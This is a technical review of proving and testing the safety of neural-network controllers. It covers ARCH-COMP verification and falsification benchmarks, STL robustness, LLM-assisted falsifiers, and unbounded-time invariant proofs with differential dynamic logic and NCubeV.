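A rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor model libraries cut the time for its double pendulum proof from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 in 2026, with the same 72 boxes and settings. Part of that gain only recovered lost speed, because changes to the compiler of Julia, the programming language it uses, had slowed down the old code. The proof took 25 minutes in 2024, so it is now a little under twice as fast as it was then. A few of JuliaReach's shorter analyses, including attitude control and docking, took longer in 2026 than before.

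CORA's sevenfold gain on the quadrotor came in 2025, when its developers adjusted the settings for every benchmark. Such gains show what a tool can do when experts tune it, but they don't necessarily reflect a better method.

### Docking has almost no margin at the start

The docking specification limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 + 2·n·d, where d is its distance from the target and n = 0.001027. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to this formula, which is nonlinear because both speed and distance involve square roots of sums of squares. No other benchmark has a nonlinear specification.

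The numbers suggest a second reason. The spacecraft's two position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and its two velocities between −0.28 and 0.28. At the nearest corner:

- the distance is √(70² + 70²) = 98.99;
- the speed limit is 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 98.99 = 0.4033;
- the highest possible speed is √(0.28² + 0.28²) = 0.3960.

The margin is 0.0073, or about 7 millimetres per second if distances are in metres. A set whose velocity ranges were 2 per cent too wide at this corner would overlap the unsafe states.

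The controller also has to act, whereas one that did nothing would pass the cruise control benchmark. A spacecraft that started at this corner at full speed towards the target and never fired its thrusters would break the speed limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls as the distance to the target shrinks.

JuliaReach's partial proof covers all the initial positions, but with the initial velocity ranges halved. Halving them lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198, which makes the smallest margin 28 times as large. The proof takes 7.5 seconds, despite the nonlinear formula.

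CORA's computed set most likely grows out of control because of the network, which has 512 tanh neurons and receives a wide range of states every second. The plant is a less likely cause because its equations are linear, and the specification cannot be the cause because CORA does not use it to compute the set.

It is also possible that the specification is false. Simulations have shown no violation, but their random starting points rarely fall near the corner with the smallest margin.

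### CartPole leaves no room for small errors

CartPole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds. After 8 seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero and stay there for 2 more seconds. The position and angle may start up to 0.1 from zero, so the closed loop has to shrink the largest deviations by a factor of 100 over 400 commands.

A rough calculation shows how precise a tool has to be. Suppose every deviation shrinks by the same 1.15 per cent at each command, which is just enough. The errors that the tool adds to its set shrink at this rate too, but it adds a new one at every command, so after 400 commands they total about 87 times a single error. A tool that widened its set by only 0.000012 in each direction per command would therefore use up the whole tolerance of 0.001. If the real controller settles faster, the tool can add larger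 errors and stay within the tolerance.

CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after 6.5 seconds. CORA succeeded after reducing the initial range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, of the original volume.

CORA's proof covers the middle box, where the pole starts closest to upright. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of this size, three along each side. At 227 seconds per box, that is about five hours of computing, which would be practical, but the outer boxes contain larger angles and may need more precision or smaller pieces.

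One tool, GoTube, did return "verified" for the full set, in 40 seconds. It competed only in 2024. GoTube uses optimisation to build a tube around the runs, without passing errors from one time step to the next. However, the tube contains all runs only with a chosen level of confidence, which GoTube's developers set to 90 per cent.

GoTube gave the same verdict as the other tools on every full instance they decided, and it needed only 8 seconds for the quadrotor. It succeeded on docking only after halving the initial set. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the results impressive but question whether comparing GoTube with the other four tools is fair. If each of its 15 positive verdicts on full instances had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, one or two errors would be unsurprising. For many benchmarks, it also computed the tube only at separate moments, so it could miss a brief violation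 between them. Its CartPole result is good evidence that the controller works, but the instance still needs a proof.

### The quadrotor and the size of the initial set

The quadrotor's three positions and three velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA verified the specification for this whole set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach cut the set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved the specification only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004.

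That range is a hundredth of the original width in six variables, so JuliaReach's set has 10⁻¹² of the original volume. Covering the full set with such boxes would take 10¹² analyses, or about 300,000 years on a single processor at 9.5 seconds each. JuliaReach needs a tighter method here, although splitting can be enough when a tool's sets are only slightly too coarse.

The attitude control benchmark has a network of the same shape as the quadrotor's, with three layers of 64 neurons, and the same control period of 0.1 seconds. Yet CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified it in 3 to 7 seconds. Each of its six variables starts in a range only 0.01 wide. JuliaReach can handle the quadrotor at a similar width, 0.008, and takes about as long. The quadrotor also has twice as many variables and a longer horizon, but the width of the initial set seems to be the main obstacle for JuliaReach.

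A network's size poorly predicts how hard a proof will be. Three tools verified the unicycle's 500-neuron controller in about 7 to 11 seconds, while CORA took almost seven minutes on the standard navigation controller, which has only 128 neurons.

### Training can make a controller easier to verify

The two navigation controllers differ only in how the developers trained them, on individual states or on whole sets of states. CORA's times differ by a factor of 181, and the other tools show the same tendency:

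- CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one, with a sixfold difference in time.
- JuliaReach verified only the set-trained controller.
- NNV also verified only the set-trained controller in 2025, in 405 seconds.

The training made almost no difference for GoTube, however, which took 5.02 seconds with the standard controller and 4.99 with the set-trained one. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers satisfy the specification. Set-based training made this easier to prove with methods that pass sets through the network. A likely reason is that it penalises networks whose outputs vary a lot over a small set of inputs, and such networks also produce wide over-approximations.

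So an engineer who needs a proof can make progress by changing the controller instead of waiting for a better tool. But the evidence comes from only one pair of networks on one simple robot, and the results do not show whether set-based training makes the robot slower or less efficient.

An unknown verdict can be temporary. CORA returned unknown for the standard controller after 8 seconds in 2024, but a year later it succeeded in about seven minutes by splitting the initial set repeatedly. It also returned unknown for the double pendulum, after less than 6 seconds. Both tools that verified that instance had to split the initial set, into 225 and 72 boxes. CORA might succeed there too if its developers allowed it more time.

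### The single pendulum and the timing of feedback

The single pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, falling at up to 0.2 radians per second. The controller has half a second to bring the angle between 0 and 1 radian, and must keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this requirement under sample-and-hold, with a control period of 0.05 seconds. immrax, which assumes continuous feedback, falsified it. Its simulated run from the largest starting angle and velocity is still outside the safe range after 0.5 seconds.

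A controller that reacts instantly can do worse than one that reacts late. The plant x' = u with the network −3x is an example, even though it became unstable when the network acted only once a second. Here x again starts at 1, and it must be at most 0.2 after half a second.

- With continuous feedback, x shrinks to e^(−1.5) = 0.223, so the specification fails.
- With a new command every 0.05 seconds, each period multiplies x by 0.85. After ten periods x is 0.85¹⁰ = 0.197, and the specification holds.

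The held command is slightly stronger than the continuous one throughout each period because the network calculated it when x was larger. A proof for one kind of feedback therefore does not guarantee the same result for the other.

Such a reversal is possible only when the margin is small, and other results suggest that the pendulum has a small margin. JuliaReach had to use 12 boxes and an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for this two-variable problem, and NNV used 1,400 boxes in 2025.

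No other tool in the competition can check immrax's result, because none of them uses continuous feedback. The result also appears to come from an ordinary simulation, so the evidence is weaker than for the violations that CORA and JuliaReach enclosed in sets.

### Contradictory reports on attitude control

In the 2026 report, immrax's results table has a cross for attitude control, meaning "falsified", but according to the text, immrax verified the benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues then name attitude control and the single pendulum as cases where continuous feedback can change the outcome.

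The contradiction already appears in the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, which also has a cross in the table and the same sentence about a successful verification. Its closing discussion adds that immrax found counterexamples for both benchmarks.

The developers describe such a counterexample for the single pendulum. For attitude control, they describe none in either year and show only a computed reachable set. This makes a mistake in the table somewhat more likely than a mistake in the text. Such a mistake could have come from the benchmark's description, which gives the aim as showing that the specification does not hold. The reports are not enough to settle this, and rerunning the published code would be the obvious check. Until then, the single pendulum is the only well-documented case in the competition in which continuous feedback reversed a verdict.

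TORA's sigmoid controller has a less visible discrepancy. The benchmark description gives the command as 11f, where f is the network's output. CROWN-Reach's developers noted in 2024 that they had used 22(f − 0.5), which they describe as the version used in the competition. If the last layer is a sigmoid, f lies between 0 and 1, so their formula gives commands from −11 to 11, while 11f gives only 0 to 11 and can push the weight in only one direction. The 2026 description still uses 11f, so a newcomer who followed it might report a failure that the competition's system does not have.

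### Why the "more robust" controller fails

The double pendulum has two controllers, which the benchmark calls "less robust" and "more robust". The less robust one passes and the more robust one fails. The comparison is misleading because the two have different specifications:

| | "Less robust" controller | "More robust" controller |
|---|---|---|
| Control period | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Time horizon | 1 s | 0.4 s |
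| Allowed range for all angles and angular velocities | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Verdict | verified by two tools | falsified by three tools |

In both cases, the two angles and two angular velocities start between 1 and 1.3. For the more robust controller, the upper limit is only 0.2 above the highest starting value, compared with 0.7 for the other.

This makes a big difference to the controller's task. Under constant braking, a joint that starts at an angle of 1.3 radians and moves outwards at 1.3 radians per second must slow by at least 1.3²/(2 × 0.2) = 4.2 radians per second squared to stay below 1.5 radians, but only 1.2 to stay below 2 radians for one second. The stricter box also leaves less room for swinging back, because the angular velocities must not fall below −1.5.

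CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found the violation by starting all four variables at 1.3. In JuliaReach's analysis, it occurs within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. The competition does not test either controller against the other's specification, so its results do not show which controller is more robust.

### Hand-tuned settings, custom code and small networks

The hand-tuning can be extensive. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and the number of boxes ranged from 1 to 240. Its boxes for the single pendulum also differ in size. The published times cover only the final run, not the hours or days a developer may have spent finding these settings.

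Tuned results overstate what someone with a new problem can expect on the first attempt. Tuning does not make a proof less trustworthy, since poor settings in a sound tool lead only to an unknown verdict. In 2024 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed an "out of the box" comparison, with unseen benchmarks and no tuning. The next two rounds reused the same twelve problems and again relied on tuned settings.

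Developers can keep adjusting their tools to a fixed set of problems, so some of the improvements since 2024 may not carry over to other problems. But JuliaReach's rewrite made several analyses faster with unchanged settings, so it should also benefit users with other problems.

Custom code is a bigger concern than tuning because it can introduce new errors. A serious error is unlikely in CORA's and JuliaReach's VerticalCAS programs, because CROWN-Reach produced matching verdicts.

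The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Tools that analyse networks in isolation can handle some much larger ones. CROWN-Reach's developers write that their method for bounding networks scales to very large ones, but no benchmark in the suite tests this claim in a closed loop.

Other additions could be harder for the tools than larger networks. Cameras and laser scanners provide many more than 12 inputs, and each uncertain input is one more variable to enclose or split. In 2024 the organisers also planned to add plants modelled as hybrid automata, which they expected to be very challenging for current tools, but the suite still had none by 2026.

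## What does searching for failures show when proof is out of reach?

Falsification is the search for a run that violates the specification. It needs only a simulator, whereas a verification tool needs the plant's equations and has to enclose every possible run. Engineers can therefore apply falsification to large models with many modes. The search either finds a violating run or uses up its allotted simulations without proving that the system meets the specification.

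### Measuring how close a run comes to failing

The search works better if each simulation returns a distance from failure instead of just a pass or fail. To get this number, engineers write the specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard definition of the number, which is the robustness of a formula on a given run:

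- for a comparison h(x) ≥ 0, the robustness is the value of h at that moment;
- for "not A", it is minus the robustness of A;
- for "A and B", it is the smaller of the two robustness values, and for "A or B" the larger;
- for "always A" over a time interval, it is the smallest robustness A has at any moment in the interval;
- for "eventually A" over a time interval, it is the largest.

A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates it.

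For example, suppose a reactor's temperature is 530, 545, 556, 552 and 541 degrees at seconds 0 to 4.

- "Always at most 560" has margins of 30, 15, 4, 8 and 19. The smallest is 4, so the run passes by 4 degrees.
- "Eventually at most 535, between seconds 1 and 4" has margins of −10, −21, −17 and −6. The largest is −6, so the run fails by 6 degrees.
- "At seconds 0 to 2, whenever the temperature is above 550, it is below 545 within two seconds" combines both operators. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so each second contributes the larger of two numbers: 20 and 15 at second 0, 5 and 0 at second 1, and −6 and 4 at second 2. The smallest of 20, 5 and 4 is 4, so the run passes.

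The calculation uses only five readings. If the temperature peaked between two of them, the true robustness could be lower.

Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem:

1. Describe each input signal by a few numbers, such as the throttle position at seven moments, with a rule for filling in the rest.
2. Simulate the system with these inputs and compute the robustness.
3. If it is negative, stop and report the run.
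4. Otherwise, let an optimisation method choose new numbers that should lower it, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Seven numbers describe the throttle over 50 seconds, and three describe the brake. The car reaches 119.6 within 20 seconds if it has full throttle at only the first three points, which gives a robustness of +0.42. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, which the specification allows. If it has full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 within 20 seconds, and the robustness is −0.21.

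### The falsification competition

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which eight tools took part. Several of the category's models have the modes that the neural verification category lacks. The car above has an automatic transmission with four gears. An F-16 fighter with a ground collision avoidance system has 16 continuous variables, and a state machine with guards chooses its manoeuvres.

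Two models have neural controllers. One network moves a levitating magnet to a reference position. Whenever the magnet is too far from the reference, it must get close enough within two seconds and stay there for one second. The other network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory of earlier inputs. It controls a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. Neither description mentions modes in the plant, so even this suite mostly tests switching and neural control separately.

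Each tool gets ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Its score consists of the number of successful attempts and the mean and median number of simulations they needed. The table shows some results for the fixed input format, in which all tools search the same kind of signal. Each cell gives the successes out of ten and the mean number of simulations.

| Requirement | Random sampling | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
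|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10; 31 | 8; 473 | 10; 1 | 5; 1,132 |
| Car: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10; 19 | 10; 21 | 7; 52 | 10; 1 | 10; 14 |
| Car: first gear, once engaged, lasts 2.5 s | 10; 21 | 10; 41 | 10; 34 | 10; 36 | 10; 10 |
| Car: fourth gear, once engaged, lasts 2.5 s | 10; 48 | 10; 23 | 10; 40 | 10; 161 | 10; 37 |
| Magnet: settles after a change | 10; 277 | – | 10; 127 | 10; 158 | 10; 76 |

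CRLFal trains a network by reinforcement learning to choose harmful inputs and stops after 100 simulations. GLLMPro prompts a large language model, GPT-5, to suggest inputs. Ψ-TaLiRo fits a statistical model to the robustness values found so far and uses it to choose the next input.

No tool is best on every requirement, and random sampling is competitive on the gear requirements. Small changes to the problem also affect the results. When the organisers loosened the magnet's tolerance from 3 to 4 per cent of the reference (plus a small constant), ForeSee's successes fell from ten to five and Ψ-TaLiRo's from ten to none. For the first-gear requirement, random sampling succeeded in every attempt with the fixed input format, but only once in ten with the format that lets participants choose how to construct the signals.

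The steam condenser shows that an unsuccessful search does not prove a requirement holds. No tool found a violation in 2026, when FReaK did not take part, but Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, reports that FReaK had found one in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK learns a simple linear model from a few simulations, computes that model's reachable set, picks the run in the set with the lowest robustness, and tries it on the real simulator.

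The mean number of simulations needs care too, because it leaves out failed attempts. A tool that gives up early can therefore look fast.

### Neural and conventional controllers on the same plants

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) compares neural controllers with conventional ones on the same plant, which the competition does not do. It covers nine models, including cruise control, automatic parking, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing and a wind turbine. Each model came with a conventional controller. Five used model predictive control, and most of the others used PID control, which computes a command from the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Song and colleagues trained neural replacements by reinforcement learning.

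They first ran each system on 100 random inputs. The conventional controllers met the strictest safety requirements at least as well as the neural ones on seven of the nine plants. The neural controllers did better on the other two, the steam condenser and a water tank, where the PID controllers overshot their targets.

Song and colleagues then applied four search methods, with 30 attempts per controller and up to 300 simulations per attempt. The searches found failures in eight of the nine conventional controllers and at least 11 of the 23 neural ones. Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for neural controllers. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence for this conclusion, since the controller may be safe.

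Better evidence comes from controllers in which one method found a failure and another did not. Four methods each made 30 attempts to find a failure in one neural controller for an engine's fuel. One method succeeded in all 30 attempts, another in 10, and the other two in none. With the conventional controller, the first two methods never succeeded, and the other two succeeded 9 and 11 times. So an engineer should try several methods. The results don't show that neural controllers are harder to test than conventional ones.

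Song and colleagues also combined the two kinds of controller by switching between them according to the situation, choosing one at random at regular intervals, or averaging their commands. The table shows how many of the four search methods' 120 attempts succeeded, so lower numbers are better for the controller.

| Controller | Cruise control | Fuel control | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
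| Conventional | 21 | 20 | 118 |
| Neural, least often broken | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching by situation | 13 | 0 | 25 |
| Random choice every 0.1 s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice every second | 5 | 59 | 90 |
| Average of both commands | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Song and colleagues recommend switching by situation, which did well on other measures, such as the average error. But in these safety searches, averaging did at least as well, and no combination beat the best neural controller. The two random versions differ only in how often they switch. Choosing ten times a second probably acts much like averaging, because the plant responds too slowly to follow each choice, while choosing once a second leaves a bad command in place long enough to do harm.

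### What has followed

Song and colleagues called for search methods that use the network's structure. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI as the first such method to use coverage, a measure of how much of a network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. Its outer loop searches for inputs that trigger new behaviour, and its inner loop tries to lower the robustness of promising ones.

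Lyu, one of Song's co-authors, proposed five new test models for the 2025 competition. They consist entirely of recurrent networks trained on runs that satisfy a chosen formula. No tool found a failure in the second model in 2025 or 2026.

The newest approach uses language models, which can draw on the meaning of a requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, on 21 competition requirements. It ranked first or joint first on 14 against the 2025 entrants, and on six it found a violation with its first simulation in every attempt. A language model can infer from the words "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle is worth trying, before any simulation has produced information for a numerical optimiser to use.

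An experiment with a smaller language model supports this explanation. When the prompt listed the car's ten input numbers without names, the model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one attempt out of ten. With the names and the formula, it needed 1.4 simulations on average and always succeeded.

The advantage largely disappears when names are uninformative. LLM-Falsifier found a violation of the magnet requirement in only one of ten attempts and never found one for the steam condenser, although its limit of 100 simulations was much lower than the competition's. It is also slow, taking about 82 seconds per step on the car with the strongest language model.

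### When robustness gives no direction

LLM-Falsifier also failed on the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness can take only a few values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the robustness gets stuck at levels such as 0.5. If every nearby input gives the same value, an optimiser has no direction to follow, and the search becomes little better than random sampling.

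A formula that mixes quantities on different scales can cause similar trouble. One requirement for the car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm during the 30 seconds and the speed peaks at 30 during the first 4. The robustness is the larger of the distances from the two limits, 400 and 5, so it is 400. If the speed peaks at 34 instead, the car is closer to its speed limit, but the robustness is still 400. ForeSee addresses this by measuring the distance for selected parts of the formula and treating the others as simply true or false.

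### Why rare modes escape random sampling

Suppose a random run enters a dangerous mode with probability p. It misses the mode with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If each run has probability p = 0.0001 of reaching the mode, the chance that N = 10,000 independent runs all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Reducing that risk to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 runs.

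Such small probabilities arise easily. If a failure requires four independent switches, each with probability 0.1, then p = 0.0001. The probability can be just as small without modes if the failure lies in a corner of the initial set. The spacecraft docking benchmark has four uncertain variables, so a random start has a probability of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 of having every variable in the tenth of its range nearest a given corner.

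Modes are especially troublesome because there may be no warning nearby. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, analyses the related problem of checking a simulator against samples of the true system. Suppose the outputs of both change by at most L per unit of change in the input. Their difference can then change by at most 2L per unit. If they differ by η at one point, they must differ by more than a tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

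(η − ε)/(2L).

With η = 1, ε = 0.1 and L = 5, this radius is 0.09, so the error occupies a region that samples can hit. If a reset changes the state abruptly, there is no finite L, and the faulty region can be arbitrarily thin. A search for failures has the same difficulty because a run that just misses a guard can look ordinary.

Aguilar Martín's experiments include a cart that stops abruptly when it hits a wall. With the wall at its furthest position, only 0.24 per cent of random runs touch it, so there is about a 9 per cent chance that 1,000 runs all miss it. A planner then used a simulator without the wall to choose the cart's movements. It drove the cart into the wall in every episode, because the simulator showed a large reward on the other side. The probability of a failure in testing can therefore differ greatly from its probability in use.

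### What a confidence interval covers

If N independent random runs contain no failure, we can still put an upper limit on p, the probability that a run fails. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which N runs would have a 5 per cent chance of containing no failure. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, or 0.0003 for 10,000 runs.

Random sampling found no violation of the car's speed limit in ten full budgets of 1,500 simulations each, which gives an upper bound of 0.0002 on the share of random inputs that fail. Yet a driver who holds the throttle fully open breaks the speed limit every time. Both results can hold because random inputs rarely combine high throttle with light braking for 20 seconds.

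"95 per cent" means that if the test campaign were repeated many times, at least 95 per cent of the limits would lie above the true p. It is not the probability that the system is safe. Even a correct limit of 0.0002 would allow 200 failures in a million runs. The formula requires independent runs, so it does not apply to a guided search, which chooses each run based on earlier ones.

Part-X, another method in Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of failing inputs during a guided search. It divides the input space into regions and fits a statistical model of the robustness in each. The accuracy of its interval for that share depends on those models. For a requirement that second gear, once engaged, must last 2.5 seconds, the published 95 per cent interval runs from zero to zero. But Part-X found violations in all ten attempts, and random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find one, which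 suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these intervals in depth. A likely cause is that robustness takes only a few values for this gear requirement, which the statistical models handle poorly.

### A violation in the model

Numerical error in a simulation can produce a false violation, and the car's full-throttle run exceeds the limit by only 0.2. The competition therefore uses an independent program to rerun the reported inputs. The program did not confirm some violations from FalCAuN, which evaluates formulas only at separate moments and can miss what happens between them. It also rejected valid inputs because the results file had rounded a throttle angle just below 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, which is forbidden.

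Even a confirmed violation proves only that the model can fail. The transmission benchmark allows full throttle and full braking at the same time, so a search may find a failure that no sensible driver would cause. The simulator may also leave out something that would prevent the failure in the real machine, such as an end stop. An engineer who finds a violation therefore has to check whether the inputs are realistic and then try to reproduce the run in a more detailed simulator or, if it is safe, on the real machine.

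## Can a neural controller be proved safe for all time?

Some neural controllers can be proved safe for all time, at least for some models, if someone finds an invariant. An invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave. The system therefore stays safe for as long as it runs.

The neural category of ARCH-COMP requires safety proofs over at most 40 seconds. Its cruise control instance covers only 5 seconds, so short that a controller that does nothing passes. Newer work often keeps such time limits. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a verifier for neural feedback systems, still defines each problem with a fixed number of time steps. But a cruise controller must be safe however long the trip lasts, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic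 Logic*.

In principle, a tool could extend a guarantee by computing more steps. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that the time limit is negligible in theory, but that over-approximation restricts guarantees to a few seconds in practice. A guarantee that short covers very little of a flight of several hours.

### Braking distance as an invariant

Teuber and colleagues use a cruise control model with only two variables. Let p be the gap to the car ahead and v the closing speed, which is positive when the gap shrinks. The car ahead keeps a constant speed. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses an acceleration a between −B (full braking) and A, so

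p' = −v and v' = a.

The paper defines speed in the opposite direction, and the sign of a differs between its main text and appendix, so anyone who copies the formulas should check them first.

A collision means p ≤ 0. The condition p > 0 is not an invariant, because a car one metre behind another and closing at 10 metres per second is about to violate it. The invariant has to leave room for braking. Under full braking, the closing speed reaches zero after v/B seconds, and in that time the gap shrinks by

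v·(v/B) − ½B(v/B)² = v²/(2B).

The car can therefore avoid driving into the one ahead if p ≥ v²/(2B). For a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², this gives 10 metres. At exactly 10 metres, the cars touch just as their speeds match, so avoiding all contact requires a slightly larger gap. The paper's printed invariant uses ≥, which allows this borderline case, while a strict > would exclude it.

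With a gap of 9 metres, even full braking ends in a collision at √(100 − 90), or about 3.2 m/s. This state belongs to the losing set, the states from which no sequence of control actions can avoid an unsafe state. While the cars are closing, the losing set consists of all states with p < v²/(2B). The states with a larger gap form the largest region in which a controller can stay for ever. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) deals with systems that have no such simple formula. It computes an inner approximation of the region, whose states can all be kept safe with the right commands, and an outer approximation, outside which every state is in the losing set.

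The controller also needs room for the time until its next decision. Suppose that the car closing at 10 m/s first accelerates at 2 m/s² for one period of 0.1 seconds:

- the gap shrinks by 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres;
- the closing speed rises to 10.2 m/s;
- braking from that speed takes 10.2²/10 = 10.404 metres.

It needs a gap of about 11.41 metres to do this safely. Holding its speed for the same period would take 11 metres. In general, an acceleration a is safe for one period if

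p − vT − ½aT² > (v + aT)²/(2B).

Rules like this one make up a control envelope, which specifies the actions a controller may take in each state but not which one to take. The controller may always brake fully, and it may take any other action if there is enough room.

### Proving the envelope in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for statements about hybrid systems, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. The model is a program that repeats two steps any number of times. The controller chooses an acceleration, and the plant then evolves for at most T seconds. The safety formula is true if every run of this program ends in a safe state. Since a run may end after any number of rounds and at any point while the plant is evolving, the formula covers every moment of a trip, with no limit on the trip's length.

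A proof about the loop has three parts:

1. Every initial state lies in the invariant.
2. If a round starts in the invariant, it also ends there.
3. Every state in the invariant is safe.

The result for any number of rounds follows by induction. The second part involves differential equations, but the prover does not have to solve them. Under full braking, for example, the quantity 2Bp − v² changes at the rate

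2B·(−v) − 2v·(−B) = 0.

This quantity stays constant during braking, so if it is positive when braking begins, both it and the gap stay positive. The same kind of argument works for equations whose solutions have no formula. A, B and T can remain symbols, so one proof covers cars with strong or weak brakes.

### From the envelope to the network

This proof does not yet cover a neural network, and Mitsch notes that putting a whole network into such a model usually makes the analysis infeasible. Teuber and colleagues keep the network separate from the model. Their method, VerSAILLE, uses an existing technique, ModelPlex, to turn the proved envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted new accelerations. The network then only has to output a permitted acceleration for every p and v in the invariant.

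With B = 5, T = 0.1, a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 11.2 metres, the network may command an acceleration of up to about 0.97 m/s². If it commands 2 m/s², it violates the condition. The car would not crash during that period, but it would enter the losing set.

The condition contains no time horizon or differential equation because the envelope proof already covers both. A verifier that analyzes only the network can check it. Teuber and colleagues prove that the envelope's guarantee applies for unlimited time to any network that satisfies the condition.

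Ordinary network verifiers cannot handle the condition as it stands, because they accept only linear constraints and it contains v². Teuber and colleagues therefore built NCubeV (written N³V in their paper), which works as follows:

1. It encloses each curve between pieces of straight lines.
2. It divides the possible inputs into regions that do not overlap, and asks an existing verifier, nnenum, for every violation in each region.
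3. Around each reported violation, it finds the area in which no ReLU changes sides. The network is a single linear function there, so NCubeV can substitute that function into the original condition and check it exactly.

The last step removes false alarms caused by the straight-line approximations. Because of the division into regions, NCubeV produced about 19,000 queries for the aircraft networks described below, where simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

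### What NCubeV found

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained one network with two layers of 64 neurons and another with four. They allowed gaps of up to 100 and relative speeds of up to 200 in either direction, with T = 0.1 and A = B = 100. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the straight-line approximation.

The larger network was unsafe. It output a forbidden acceleration for about 3 per cent of inputs, and one of these errors, at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, led to a crash. Holding that speed for one period would cut the gap to 2.5, which is less than the braking distance of 25²/200, or about 3.1.

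Teuber and colleagues retrained the network, starting some runs in the regions where NCubeV had found violations. After two rounds, only gaps below 0.08 remained unsafe, and for these the researchers propose an emergency brake as a backup. NCubeV certified the rest in 70 to 124 seconds using its straight-line approximations. They did not have to repeat the envelope proof, because it does not depend on the network's weights.

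The aircraft case uses larger relatives of the VerticalCAS networks, with six layers of 45 neurons instead of five layers of 20. The invariant came from an earlier published proof about ACAS X. NCubeV examined eight networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", and assumed that the intruder flies level:

- the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, which took 0.35 and 0.28 hours to prove;
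- the other six are unsafe, and listing all their faulty regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours each.

In one failure, the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then changes the advisory to a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they also found failures in the two "safe" networks through a partial search.

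Even for level flight, proving two networks safe does not prove the whole system safe, because the system can switch from a correct network to a faulty one. A full proof would have to show that the system stays within the envelope under all the networks that can follow one another.

A third controller steered an airship in random wind. It did very well on average, but NCubeV showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely gusts made it fail.

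### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a single function φ of the state. The invariant consists of the states where φ is zero or negative. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, give these conditions:

- φ(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- φ(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- for a plant x' = f(x), the rate of change ∇φ(x)·f(x) is negative wherever φ(x) = 0;
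- for a system that moves in steps from x to f(x), the previous condition becomes φ(f(x)) ≤ φ(x) for every state.

A hybrid system also requires checking that no jump resets a state from φ ≤ 0 to φ > 0.

Suppose the plant is x' = u, the network is −3x, x starts between −1 and 1, and every state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. The function φ(x) = x² − 1 meets the first two conditions. If the network responds continuously, φ changes at the rate 2x·(−3x) = −6x², which is −6 at the boundary, so the system is safe for all time. If the network instead issues one command every 0.1 seconds, x becomes 0.7x by the next reading, so φ never increases from one reading to the next. Between readings x moves in a straight line, so it stays inside the invariant. With one command per second, x becomes −2x and φ grows by 3x². No other φ would prove safety in this case, because the loop is unstable.

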